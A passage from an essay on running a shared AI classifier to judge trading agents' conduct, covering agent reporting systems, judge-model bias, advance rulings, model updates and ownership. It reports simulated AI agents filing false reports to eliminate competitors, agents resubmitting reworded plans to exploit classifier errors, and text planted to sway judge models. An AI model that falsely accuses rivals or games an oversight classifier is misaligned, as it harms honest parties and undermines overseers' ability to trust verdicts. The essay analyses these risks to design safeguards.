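A supplier or rival might also falsely accuse the retailer. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, by Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt, shows how badly a simple reporting system can fail when this happens. Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments in which AI agents compete. In one, agents advertise products on social media and simulated users vote for the best posts. In another, pairs of chatbots answer the same request and users choose between them. In the third, agents fish in a shared lake whose stock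 can collapse. Each environment had written norms, adapted from sources such as Meta's advertising policies and a United Nations code for fisheries.

Half the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. Others were told to win at all costs, and in some versions they were also given a hint or an explicit order to misuse the reporting system. Agents could report one another over 15 rounds, and under the simplest system a single report removed the accused agent at once.

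With the specially trained bad actors, this removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the advertising and chatbot environments. Nobody had trained these agents to make false reports, but some worked out that a report could eliminate a competitor. One planned to report an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition".

In the fishing environment, the same kind of agent made mostly accurate reports, because an agent that overfished took fish from everyone and the others had an interest in reporting it. But agents ordered to win at all costs made so many false reports there that most agents were gone within three rounds.

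Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini to judge which agents had broken a norm. Its verdicts matched those of a more expensive judge, based on GPT-5.4, for 81 to 89 percent of the agents, depending on the environment. GPT-5 mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger judge found, so some of the reports counted as false may have been true.

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. The first was to have a very small model check each report before removing anyone. The second also removed any agent whose report the checker rejected. The other two gave every agent a reputation based on its past reports. With v valid reports and f false ones, an agent's reputation was

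ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the system checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent that has made false reports needs others to report the accused too.

An agent could still protect its reputation under this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. With ten of each, its reputation would be 0.52. The final version therefore makes each successive false report more costly:

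ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

When k is 3, the same agent's reputation falls to 0.07. An honest agent with ten valid reports and one mistake keeps a reputation of 0.75.

The table shows how well each system separated specially trained bad agents from good ones. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random.

| System | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
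|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check reports first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove agents whose reports fail | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and type of bad actor. Removing agents whose reports failed worked best when the bad actors had explicit orders to abuse the system, with a score of 6.83 for chatbots. But it also removed good agents that had made honest mistakes, which explains why its score in the table is 0.72, worse than chance.

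The suppliers could use reputations in a similar way, though real trade differs from these simulations. A small supplier may complain only once in ten years and so have no record. A dishonest one could return under a new company name with its reputation reset to 2/3, unless the register tied each account to a legal identity. The formula also relies on the checker being right. If the retailer's better advocate persuades the classifier to reject an honest complaint, the supplier's reputation falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and her next complaint alone won't trigger a check.

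False accusations of an unpaid judgment should be less dangerous than false accusations of bad faith, because the operator can look up whether a judgment is unpaid. Text planted in the material that a judge model reads can sway its verdict, but Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks on the checking model itself.

### Judging one's own kind

The retailer's agent and the classifier may come from the same developer. Judge models in the panel tests marked their own answers generously, but a good model's answers may deserve high marks, so a fair test has to separate favouritism from quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this for medical questions by comparing a judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of it. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than one percent of judgments.

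Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8 percent of the bias. The judges seem to favour a familiar writing style even when they don't know whose it is, so the random letters that help against sycophancy would do little to reduce this bias.

The bias can extend to related models, but not in every family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that judge images as well as text, found a preference in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Some judges score their own answers lower than other judges do, and on one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), self-preference ranged from −38 to +90 percent. An earlier study cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour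 models that behave like them, whether or not they come from the same company.

These experiments concern the quality of answers, so they are only indirect evidence about verdicts on conduct. In a dispute over an unpaid debt, writing style could affect the verdict through the retailer's explanation. If the retailer's agent wrote that explanation with the classifier's own model, the classifier might find it more convincing than the supplier's. A shared developer was not decisive in Suttle and Lillis's trials, where the judges included several OpenAI models and still found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate.

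An operator could ask each party which model its agent uses and exclude judges from that model's family. If a panel had one judge from each of five families and the two parties used models from different families on the panel, three judges would remain. If most commercial agents came to run on two or three developers' models, judges from those developers would rarely be eligible, and the panel would lose some of its most accurate members. For rules about dates and sums, the operator could more simply accept only figures and documents on a fixed form, which leaves no prose that could bias a judge.

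## Can an agent rely on an answer given in advance?

The retailer's agent could fill in such a form before it orders anything and ask whether the order would be forbidden. A verdict on planned conduct is called an advance ruling. It helps the retailer only if suppliers still honour it when they receive the order. Tax and financial authorities have long given such answers, and an automated service could borrow their rules on who may rely on an answer and for how long.

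### Letters from the tax office and the regulators

An American taxpayer planning an unusual transaction can pay the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling on how the law applies to it. Under the 2026 procedure, published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025), the taxpayer must describe the whole transaction and the business reasons for it, name the parties, attach the contracts, cite authorities on both sides and sign under penalty of perjury. The request must also disclose earlier requests on the same issue, including any that never led to a ruling. The IRS does not rule on hypothetical situations or alternative plans, and it ordinarily does not rule on one part of a larger transaction.

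An examiner who later checks the tax return asks whether the stated facts were accurate, whether the taxpayer did what it proposed, and whether the law has changed. If the taxpayer misstated or left out a controlling fact, the IRS revokes the ruling retroactively. If the agency has only changed its mind, it generally revokes the ruling only for the future, provided that the law has not changed and the taxpayer asked before acting and relied on the answer in good faith. In one letter, the IRS (2026) revoked a 2019 ruling on investment tax credits because it was reconsidering its position, but it did not make the revocation retroactive.

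Financial regulators promise less. A firm unsure whether a product would break securities law can write to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the staff are satisfied, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described (SEC, *No Action Letters*). This is a weaker assurance than a finding that the conduct is lawful, and the SEC (1980) described such letters as the views of its staff rather than of the commission. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, issues three kinds of letter, defined in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) and in a CFTC advisory.

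| Answer | Who may rely on it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| IRS letter ruling | The taxpayer who asked and, for some purposes, its shareholders | The IRS, within the limits above |
| SEC no-action letter | The firm that asked, and sometimes others with substantially similar facts | The staff only, who may change their position |
| CFTC no-action letter | Only the beneficiary it names | The division that issued it |
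| CFTC interpretative letter | Anyone, as the staff's interpretation | The division that issued it |
| CFTC exemptive letter | Only the beneficiary it names | The commission and its staff |

Some answers expire or are withdrawn. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* lists a time-limited letter sent to Paxos Trust Company in 2019 and a position given to an electronic trading network that was withdrawn in 2006. An authority can also change which questions it will answer. In May 2026 the IRS announced that it would again rule on "significant issues" within corporate spin-offs, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Will Restart ‘Significant-Issue’ Letter Rulings on Spin-Offs* (2026).

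All these letters come from an authority that can promise not to take enforcement action itself. The retailer faces no such authority, because its suppliers do the enforcing. A ruling would therefore bind nobody unless the suppliers had agreed to honour it, for instance in their terms of trade. The suppliers would also need to see the ruling. The SEC's practice is a useful model for this, because a regulation in the eCFR makes both the requests and the staff's replies public.

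### A ruling for the retailer's agent

Suppose a court entered judgment for 3,000 against the retailer on 1 March. The suppliers' rule allows thirty days to pay. The retailer paid 1,000 on 25 March, and the creditor agreed in writing to take the rest in two instalments, on 15 and 30 April. The retailer's agent wants to order stock throughout April. The rule doesn't mention instalments, so the agent asks for a ruling.

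1. The agent submits the court's case number, the instalment agreement, the orders it plans to place, its reasons for them, and any earlier requests about the same debt. A named person at the retailer confirms the facts.
2. The service checks the judgment against court records and asks the creditor whether she received the first payment and agreed to the others.
3. It compares the facts with a checklist for this kind of case, and returns the request if anything is missing.
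4. The judge models decide, with repeated draws and varied wordings to guard against a chance verdict.
5. The operator writes the verdict into a record, signs it and posts it on the public register.
6. When an order arrives, the supplier's agent looks up the record, checks that it is still in force, and accepts the order without asking a model again.

The record might look like this:

```
ruling     417
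asked by   the retailer
facts      judgment for 3,000 on 1 March; 1,000 paid 25 March;
           creditor accepts 1,000 on 15 April and 1,000 on 30 April
conduct    ordinary stock orders, 1 to 30 April
label      permitted
rule       unpaid judgments, version 4
model      panel C, instructions version 12
reliance   the retailer, and any supplier that accepts these orders
ends       30 April, or at the first missed instalment
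```

The signature is a number that the operator computes from the text with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the operator issued the record and that nobody has altered it since. If the retailer misses an instalment, the creditor reports it, and the operator marks the ruling as ended.

### Deciding without enough facts

The third step is surprisingly difficult for models. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can recognise that a case lacks the facts needed to decide it. The researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits, with help from Colorado's labour department and access to its training materials. In 56 percent of the questions, they left out one to four necessary facts, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

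Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM could all consult the relevant statutes and guidance. They got 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases right, but on average recognised only 15 percent of the incomplete cases as incomplete. Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Cases with only one missing fact were particularly hard to recognise. GPT-5.2 withheld a decision in 70 percent of the cases missing four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM did so in only 7 percent of those missing one. A request from the retailer that left out only its appeal would be one of these harder cases.

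The basic instruction probably explains part of this, because in it Afane and colleagues asked for a "clear determination" and never mentioned that a model could decline to give one. They then told the models explicitly to answer "inconclusive" if critical facts were missing. The table shows the results, in percent, along with those of their own method, SPEC, which ran on Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Complete cases right | Incomplete cases recognised |
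|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, basic instruction | 85 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2, told to hold back | 68 | 90 |
| Sonnet 4.5, basic instruction | 84 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4.5, told to hold back | 90 | 44 |
| SPEC | 89 | 89 |

The stricter instruction made GPT-5.2 too cautious, so it left more of the clear cases undecided. SPEC splits the work into separate model calls. The first lists everything the law and guidance require, without judging the case. The second marks each requirement as unaddressed or as satisfied, quoting the fact that satisfies it. The third reviews both lists and can overrule the second. The system decides the case only if no critical gap remains, and otherwise lists the facts it needs. When the researchers merged the second and third calls, the share of incomplete cases the system recognized fell from 89 to 70 percent.

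The gaps in these questions are facts deleted from complete stories. Real requests will be messier, because actual parties also contradict each other and describe things vaguely. The models tested have newer successors, so an operator would have to repeat the test on its own system.

Even at 89 percent, some rulings would rest on too few facts. If a service received fifty requests a day and half were incomplete, it would still rule on about three of the incomplete ones. The IRS puts this risk on the taxpayer, who can't rely on a ruling if a controlling fact was missing. The same rule would give the retailer a reason to disclose its appeal, but it is harsh on someone who didn't know a fact mattered. A checklist allows a fairer rule. The ruling would be void from the start if the form asked about appeals and the retailer concealed one, but if the form never asked, the ruling would lose effect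 only for future conduct. In both cases, suppliers that had already accepted orders in good faith should be protected.

### Looking for the edge of the rule

A service that answers in seconds also makes it easy to ask repeated questions. Suppose the retailer wants to know how late it can set the last instalment, and the limit lies within a 64-day range. Six questions are enough to find the exact day, because each answer halves the range. The agent can then propose the latest date that the service permits.

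One view is that this is ordinary planning. Rules exist partly so that people can know what they may do and act on it, and a retailer that pays on the last permitted day has complied. In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), the American judge Learned Hand wrote that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes as low as possible. IRS staff even consider whether a taxpayer could modify a transaction to get a favourable ruling, and they warn a taxpayer who is about to get an unfavourable one so that it can withdraw the request.

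The opposing argument is that the suppliers wrote their rule to make debtors pay, and an agent that searches for gaps in it defeats that aim. Hand himself ruled against the taxpayer in *Gregory* because her company reorganisation followed the words of the statute but served no business purpose. Software can test every such scheme, where a person with a lawyer might test three or four, so a gap that once benefited a few well-advised firms becomes available to every debtor.

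An agent can also ask repeatedly to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and the argument for planning does not justify this. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden plan has an independent 5 percent chance of being classified as "permitted". An agent that submits fifty rewordings has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one favourable answer, which would be an error and give it no information about what the suppliers allow.

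The restrictions that the authorities place on requests would stop much of this. The operator could accept one plan at a time from a named firm, require a business reason, and refuse to rule on part of a larger arrangement. It could keep every request on file, including withdrawn ones, and show the earlier answers to whoever reviews the next request. Related companies would have to share one file; otherwise the retailer could send each variation through a different subsidiary. A fee that rose with each new request about the same debt would make fifty attempts expensive without deterring a firm with one real question.

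These limits conflict with the coordination model, in which a seller can privately check any act before committing it. The conflict is smaller if the service treats two kinds of rule differently. Where a rule depends on dates and sums, the operator can publish the code and let anyone run it as often as they like, because the line between permitted and forbidden acts is already public and repeated checks reveal nothing new. Questions about open-textured rules would go through the formal procedure. The suppliers would also see each published ruling and could change the rule for later cases if they disliked what the ruling allowed.

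### When the official answer is wrong

Courts have begun to decide who pays for a machine's bad advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a passenger travelling after his grandmother's death that he could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline refused his application because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. He had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which served as evidence, as a signed record would for the retailer.

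People who rely on a government's automated answers may be worse protected than that passenger. *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), by the legal scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, studies tools such as the online assistant that the IRS offers taxpayers. It finds that these tools simplify the law, sometimes so much that their answers depart from it, and that taxpayers generally cannot hold the agency to those answers. The IRS also treats its spoken advice as non-binding. Taxpayers who can afford a formal ruling get the best protection.

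An operator could attach a disclaimer to every answer, but suppliers would then have no reason to honour the answers. The disclaimer also would not make people check the answers, because fluent text discourages checking, as *Caveat Lector* (Mik, 2024) warned lawyers.

Suppose the service wrongly permits the April orders. The retailer keeps its stock and the suppliers make their sales, but the creditor loses the pressure of a boycott. Making the retailer pay for the error would defeat the purpose of asking in advance, at least if it told the service the truth. It is probably fairest for the operator to compensate the creditor and build the cost into its fee. If 2 percent of rulings were wrong and each wrong one cost a creditor 500, a charge of 10 per ruling would cover the compensation.

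A wrong "forbidden" is harder to notice than a wrong "permitted". The retailer leaves its shelves half empty for a month, and no one learns that it could have ordered more stock unless it asks for a review.

### When the model changes

An agent may also be unable to rely on a correct ruling because the operator has since replaced the model. If the retailer asks version 1 in March and its suppliers ask version 2 in April, the retailer may face a boycott for conduct that version 1 classified as permitted. If the two versions disagree on 5 percent of cases, a retailer that acts on 200 rulings during the changeover would get about ten contrary answers.

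Changes between versions can be much larger than that. In an early measurement, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 percent in March 2023 to 51 percent in June. Newer models also differ in how readily they decide. When Afane and colleagues ran SPEC on other models with the same questions and legal materials, Gemini 3 leaned towards deciding and GPT-5.2 towards withholding a decision.

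The closest precedent for a public classifier that changes while people rely on it is Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day for newspapers, platforms and researchers. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a change log or letting users stay on an old version.

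Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version of the classifier, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. This cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

A shift in that direction would not hurt a retailer that relied on "permitted", but it could end the boycotts. Suppose the suppliers' classifier caught 80 percent of the wrongs done to a supplier, and an update cut that to 40 percent. The patient buyer in the coordination model would keep taking part, but the less patient one would stop.

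An operator comparing two versions should first run the old one twice, as Yorke did with GPT-4.1, to avoid blaming the new version for ordinary variation.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 because demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve a record. Researchers can still consult those scores after the closure, but they won't be able to score new comments with Perspective.

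### Keeping old answers good

An operator could avoid both problems by freezing a model with open weights, the downloadable numbers that determine its behaviour. No company could then retire it. The operator would also need to freeze the instructions. Hartmann and colleagues note that open models built to detect harmful content take their definitions from a prompt, and that people keep no better track of prompt versions than they did of model versions. But a frozen model can become outdated. Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, because slurs and coded language change, and debtors would likewise invent new ways to delay. Open weights would also let the retailer's agent practise on its own copy, with no fee or record of past requests to restrain it.

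Another option is an overlap period, during which the old and new versions both judge every request. The old verdict counts until a published date, and people review the cases on which the versions differ. If a retailer has fifty doubtful orders a day and the versions disagree on 3 percent of them, people would review one or two more of its orders a day. Traders would see whether the new version permitted more or less before it took effect.

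The operator could also require a new version to pass a test on settled cases. If the new version matches the accepted label on all 300 of 300 randomly chosen cases, the operator can be about 95 percent confident that it would differ on at most 1 percent of similar cases. The operator should keep part of the test secret so developers can't train a model on the answers. The operator should also count changes from permitted to forbidden separately from changes in the other direction, because an overall agreement rate would not have shown how one-sided the Perspective update was.

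These measures reduce disagreement between versions, but they don't protect the retailer when versions still disagree. That protection requires rulings to stay valid after the model that produced them is replaced. Under the procedure above, a supplier's agent reads the signed record instead of asking the new model, so it never receives a conflicting answer. If the operator later decides that the ruling was wrong, the operator can end it from a future date, as the IRS did with its 2019 letter. Keeping earlier rulings in force causes some unequal treatment, because a competitor that asks in May may be refused the permission the retailer obtained in March. Short expiry dates limit this to a few weeks or months.

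If suppliers kept copies of signed records, anyone with the public key could still verify them after the service ended. Another organisation would have to take over the service to answer new questions. Meta similarly transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

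## Who would own and control the classifier?

Control of a public classifier involves several kinds of power, which different organisations could hold. Suppliers might write the rule about unpaid judgments, a developer might train the model that applies it, and another company might run the servers. Any of them could help or harm the retailer without the other traders noticing.

### Seven points of control

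| Point of control | What its holder could do unnoticed | What would expose or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule text | Word an exception in general terms so that only one firm fits it | Published drafts that name whoever proposed each change |
| Training data | Leave out examples in which its own customers broke the rule | Tests on cases from other sources |
| Weights | Train in a preference, or run a different model from the one it announced | Outsiders who can rerun past verdicts |
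| Instructions to the model | Add a line that asks for a generous reading in some cases | Full publication, and the same reruns |
| Access | Answer small suppliers slowly or charge them more | Published fees and response times |
| Logs | Learn firms' plans from their questions | Storage with somebody else |
| Updates and shutdown | Time a change to rescue a firm that is about to lose its suppliers | A notice period before any change |

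The instructions are probably the easiest to misuse, because they are short, quick to change and usually private. Suppliers who have read the published rule may still not know how the operator has told the model to interpret it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested such instructions on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. A panel of models agreed more often about whether conduct complied with a rule when told which method of legal interpretation to use.

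That consistency is useful, but the choice of method can decide a case. Suppose the retailer files a hopeless appeal on day 29. A model told to apply the rule's exact words permits the retailer's next order because an appeal is pending, while a model told to follow the rule's purpose may forbid it.

Interference is hardest to detect when it helps only a few firms. Suppose a service gives 10,000 verdicts a month and its operator secretly changes 20 of them to help its own customers. An auditor who checks 400 verdicts at random has a 44 percent chance of missing all 20. If she knows which 50 cases involved those customers, she can check all 50.

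The auditor therefore needs to know who is behind each agent, although the model should judge without knowing. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a scheme that could allow both. It came from an August 2026 workshop on infrastructure for agents, attended by 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. Each agent would register with an outside registry and receive an identifier that, like a number plate, reveals little by itself but lets the registry trace the person or firm responsible. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive records and release them only through a legal process. The scheme doesn't include a classifier of conduct, but a classifier's operator could judge cases under such identifiers, and the registry could give the names to an auditor.

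### What each owner would hold

| Owner | What it would control | Where it would depend on others |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Everything, unless somebody else writes the rule | Hardly anywhere |
| Trade association | Rule text, access and logs | A developer, for training data and weights |
| State | Rule text, access and logs, with power to make use compulsory | Usually a developer, for the model |
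| International body | Rule text and access | A developer for the model, and a host country for the servers |
| Body chosen by lot or election | Rule text and example verdicts | Its staff for the instructions, and a developer for the weights |
| No owner | Each user has the weights and writes the rule and instructions | The original developer's training |

The model's developer would keep some influence under almost any of these owners, and it can at least repair the model, so there is a case for letting it run the whole service. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that private companies hold most of the knowledge about how advanced models behave, and that academic researchers can't afford to build comparable models.

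But the developer would be judging agents that run on its own models. If the retailer's agent is one of them, the developer may lose a customer by labelling its conduct "forbidden", but would lose nothing by labelling a rival's agent that way. Models can favour familiar writing even when nobody intends it, and here the developer would also have a motive for bias. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, partly to address this kind of conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, said that nobody could expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

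An association of suppliers would know the trade and could start without waiting for legislation, and the firms refusing orders would be applying a rule they had written themselves. But the association could also come to act like a medieval guild. Hadfield recounts that guilds kept registers of who could practise a trade, which limited entry and divided the gains among the members and the ruler. A modern association could do much the same with a rule that looks prudent, such as one that forbids credit to any retailer less than two years old. Its board members could also read the logs and infer from repeated questions about how late a debtor may pay which customer was short of cash.

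The association's labels would bind only its members. A state could require everyone to use the same classifier, and it already holds the court records. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has a public legitimacy that company policies lack, because law ideally comes from open and accountable procedures that the community accepts.

A government could also use the service against its opponents. Suppose it adds a rule against trading with firms "under investigation for threatening public order", then opens an investigation into a retailer whose owner finances the opposition. Suppliers' agents refuse the retailer's orders the same day. The government has made no arrests and seized no property, so the retailer may struggle to find an official act to challenge in court.

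An international body would make this harder for any one government and would suit cross-border trade, but its members would first have to agree whose law applied. Kolt and colleagues list several possibilities, including the place where the system operates, the developer's home country and the place where the affected people live. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. Governments that disagree may settle for vague wording, which would leave the real decisions to whoever writes the model's instructions. A powerful member might also block any update that hurt its exporters.

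### Members whom developers do not choose

Developers choose who takes part in current efforts to gather "democratic" input for AI. Supporters of the Model Specification Institution don't want developers to choose its members. This is reasonable because a developer that chose the members could get the rules it wanted without writing them itself.

But choosing the members independently is not enough, even by the supporters' own standard. They think the core of democracy is people's collective power to reshape the institutions that classify conduct, or to build new ones. A citizens' assembly has only part of that power if it can rewrite the rule but can't see the instructions or stop the developer from retiring the model.

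The selection method also affects who gains influence. Elections would give members a public mandate, but large retailers could finance candidates. Choosing members by lot would avoid campaigns, but people who serve for a few months may have to rely on permanent staff to explain the technical choices.

In Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, the organisers still had much to decide after the public had voted. About 1,000 American adults submitted more than 1,100 statements about how a model should behave and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The organisers kept the statements that reached a threshold of agreement within the opinion groups they had identified. They then rewrote these statements as instructions to choose the response with more of some quality, and trained a model on them.

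Caputo reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own, or better. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse. It is weaker evidence about who controls the model. The contribution list in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) shows that four of the researchers turned the public's statements into the constitution, and that the team also trained and evaluated the model.

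The votes also did not settle what the principles meant. He and colleagues object that phrases such as "most acceptable" give a model little guidance, and that some proposals conflicted. For example, participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The developers had to deal with such conflicts. They also had no equivalent of a legislature's debates and committee reports, which can help a court work out what a vague law was meant to do.

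In another of He and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to run a lift under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had led to a lockdown, the model shut a couple in the lift for their own safety. It later released them because keeping them there might do more harm. Whoever wrote the first law would not have controlled either decision. An institution that only wrote rules for traders would likewise not control how "good faith" was applied, so its members would need to decide some cases themselves and record their reasons.

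The experiment also left open what to do about people who lose the vote. Caputo notes that the chosen principles governed the model even when the person using it disagreed with them. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's principles can often choose another chatbot, but the retailer can't choose another label if all its suppliers follow the same one.

### Weights that anyone can run

If the weights were openly released, no owner could retire the model or secretly change everyone's copy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that check text against a written policy, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The user supplies the policy and the text, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that users decide which policy to apply and what to do with the verdict.

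OpenAI released the model with ROOST, which McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* makes the best argument for having no owner. It describes the model as a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back", and says that organisations need not adopt OpenAI's standards. Users of Perspective API had neither assurance when Jigsaw retrained it and later announced its closure.

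Letting users write their own policies makes coordination harder, however. If one supplier allows thirty days for payment and another allows fourteen, the same weights give them different labels for the retailer's order on day twenty. The ROOST Model Community, which ROOST set up alongside the release, lets users share methods and results but does not give them a common rule. Somebody must still write one and persuade the suppliers to use it.

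Small additions to the prompt matter too. One software library, described on the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, puts the policy into the model's main instructions and adds a short request to end the reply with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A less honest developer could add a sentence about favoured customers in the same place.

OpenAI's training still affects how gpt-oss-safeguard applies a user's policy. The company developed the approach in an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Suppliers can replace the policy in a minute, but they would need data and skill to change what the model learned in training. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. OpenAI built the model to moderate content, so the suppliers would first have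 to test it on trading conduct.

Open weights are most useful when there is still an official operator. The operator could publish the rule, the instructions and a fingerprint of the weights, which is a short number that changes if anybody alters the file. If the system repeats its output exactly, any supplier could then rerun a published verdict to check whether the operator had used the model and instructions it claimed. Suppliers would share one label and could detect hidden changes to it, but they would still need a way to remove an operator that openly biased the rule.

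### Private operators under licence

A government could do that by licensing private operators, along the lines of what Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Licensed private regulators would compete to work out how companies should achieve those results, and each company would have to sign up with one. A regulator whose methods failed to produce the results could lose its licence.

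Hadfield sees this as a remedy for two problems. Private firms now decide, with little public oversight, how much risk is acceptable, and governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules themselves. She expects private regulators to want more customers, which gives them a reason to make compliance cheap. But a regulator that goes too far to please its customers loses its whole business, so she thinks capture is probably no more likely than with public regulators, and may be less likely. She concedes that everything depends on how well the government supervises the private regulators.

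A public classifier would suit part of this scheme. For example, the government could require an operator to match 90 percent of jury verdicts on a secret set of cases without specifying how to build the model. Competition is harder to accommodate, because the retailer would look for a lenient classifier and the suppliers would no longer share a common label.

The threat to withdraw an operator's licence is also less credible when there is only one operator. Suppose the operator could earn an extra 30 a year by favouring firms that bring it business, but would lose 500 in future profits if it lost its licence. Favouritism is profitable only if the chance of getting caught that year is below 6 percent. But if the government is afraid to close the only classifier and would impose a fine of 50 instead, favouritism is profitable as long as that chance is below 60 percent. Operators could instead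 compete to be the sole provider for a fixed term, with the runner-up ready to take over.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American securities brokers, is a precedent for a supervised trade body. It writes rules for its member firms and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the rules. It has no competitors, and Hadfield notes that some scholars think it has become too much like a government agency to offer the benefits of a private regulator.

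California's new laws concern a different private role, the auditor. Under the text signed on 9 September and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. A company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, and these must take account of conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

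The law does not require any company to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the signed text does not include one.

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about who may audit. From 2029, anyone selling audits needed for compliance with state law must register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past twelve months. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to move some deadlines for both laws forward by about a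 year, and raised the possibility of stationing verifiers inside leading AI companies.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that separate California standards could fragment regulation.

Neither law creates anything like a public classifier, because the auditors would examine companies' systems and controls, not label an agent's conduct. But a verifier could examine a classifier's operator, and the ban on payment by result would make sense there too. The ban wouldn't remove all pressure on the verifier, since the operator could still hire a different one the next year. Industry could also capture the working groups that help the agency develop its standards. SB 813 requires these groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The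 engineers know the technology, but their employers may gain from weak standards.

### Could the suppliers just ignore it?

A classifier that can't impose penalties depends on traders to impose them, so in principle traders can stop it by ignoring its classifications when they trade. Early rulers without police faced a similar limit. The political scientist David Stasavage has documented societies on several continents in which rulers had to seek the consent of the governed, who could refuse to cooperate or leave if they disliked a decision.

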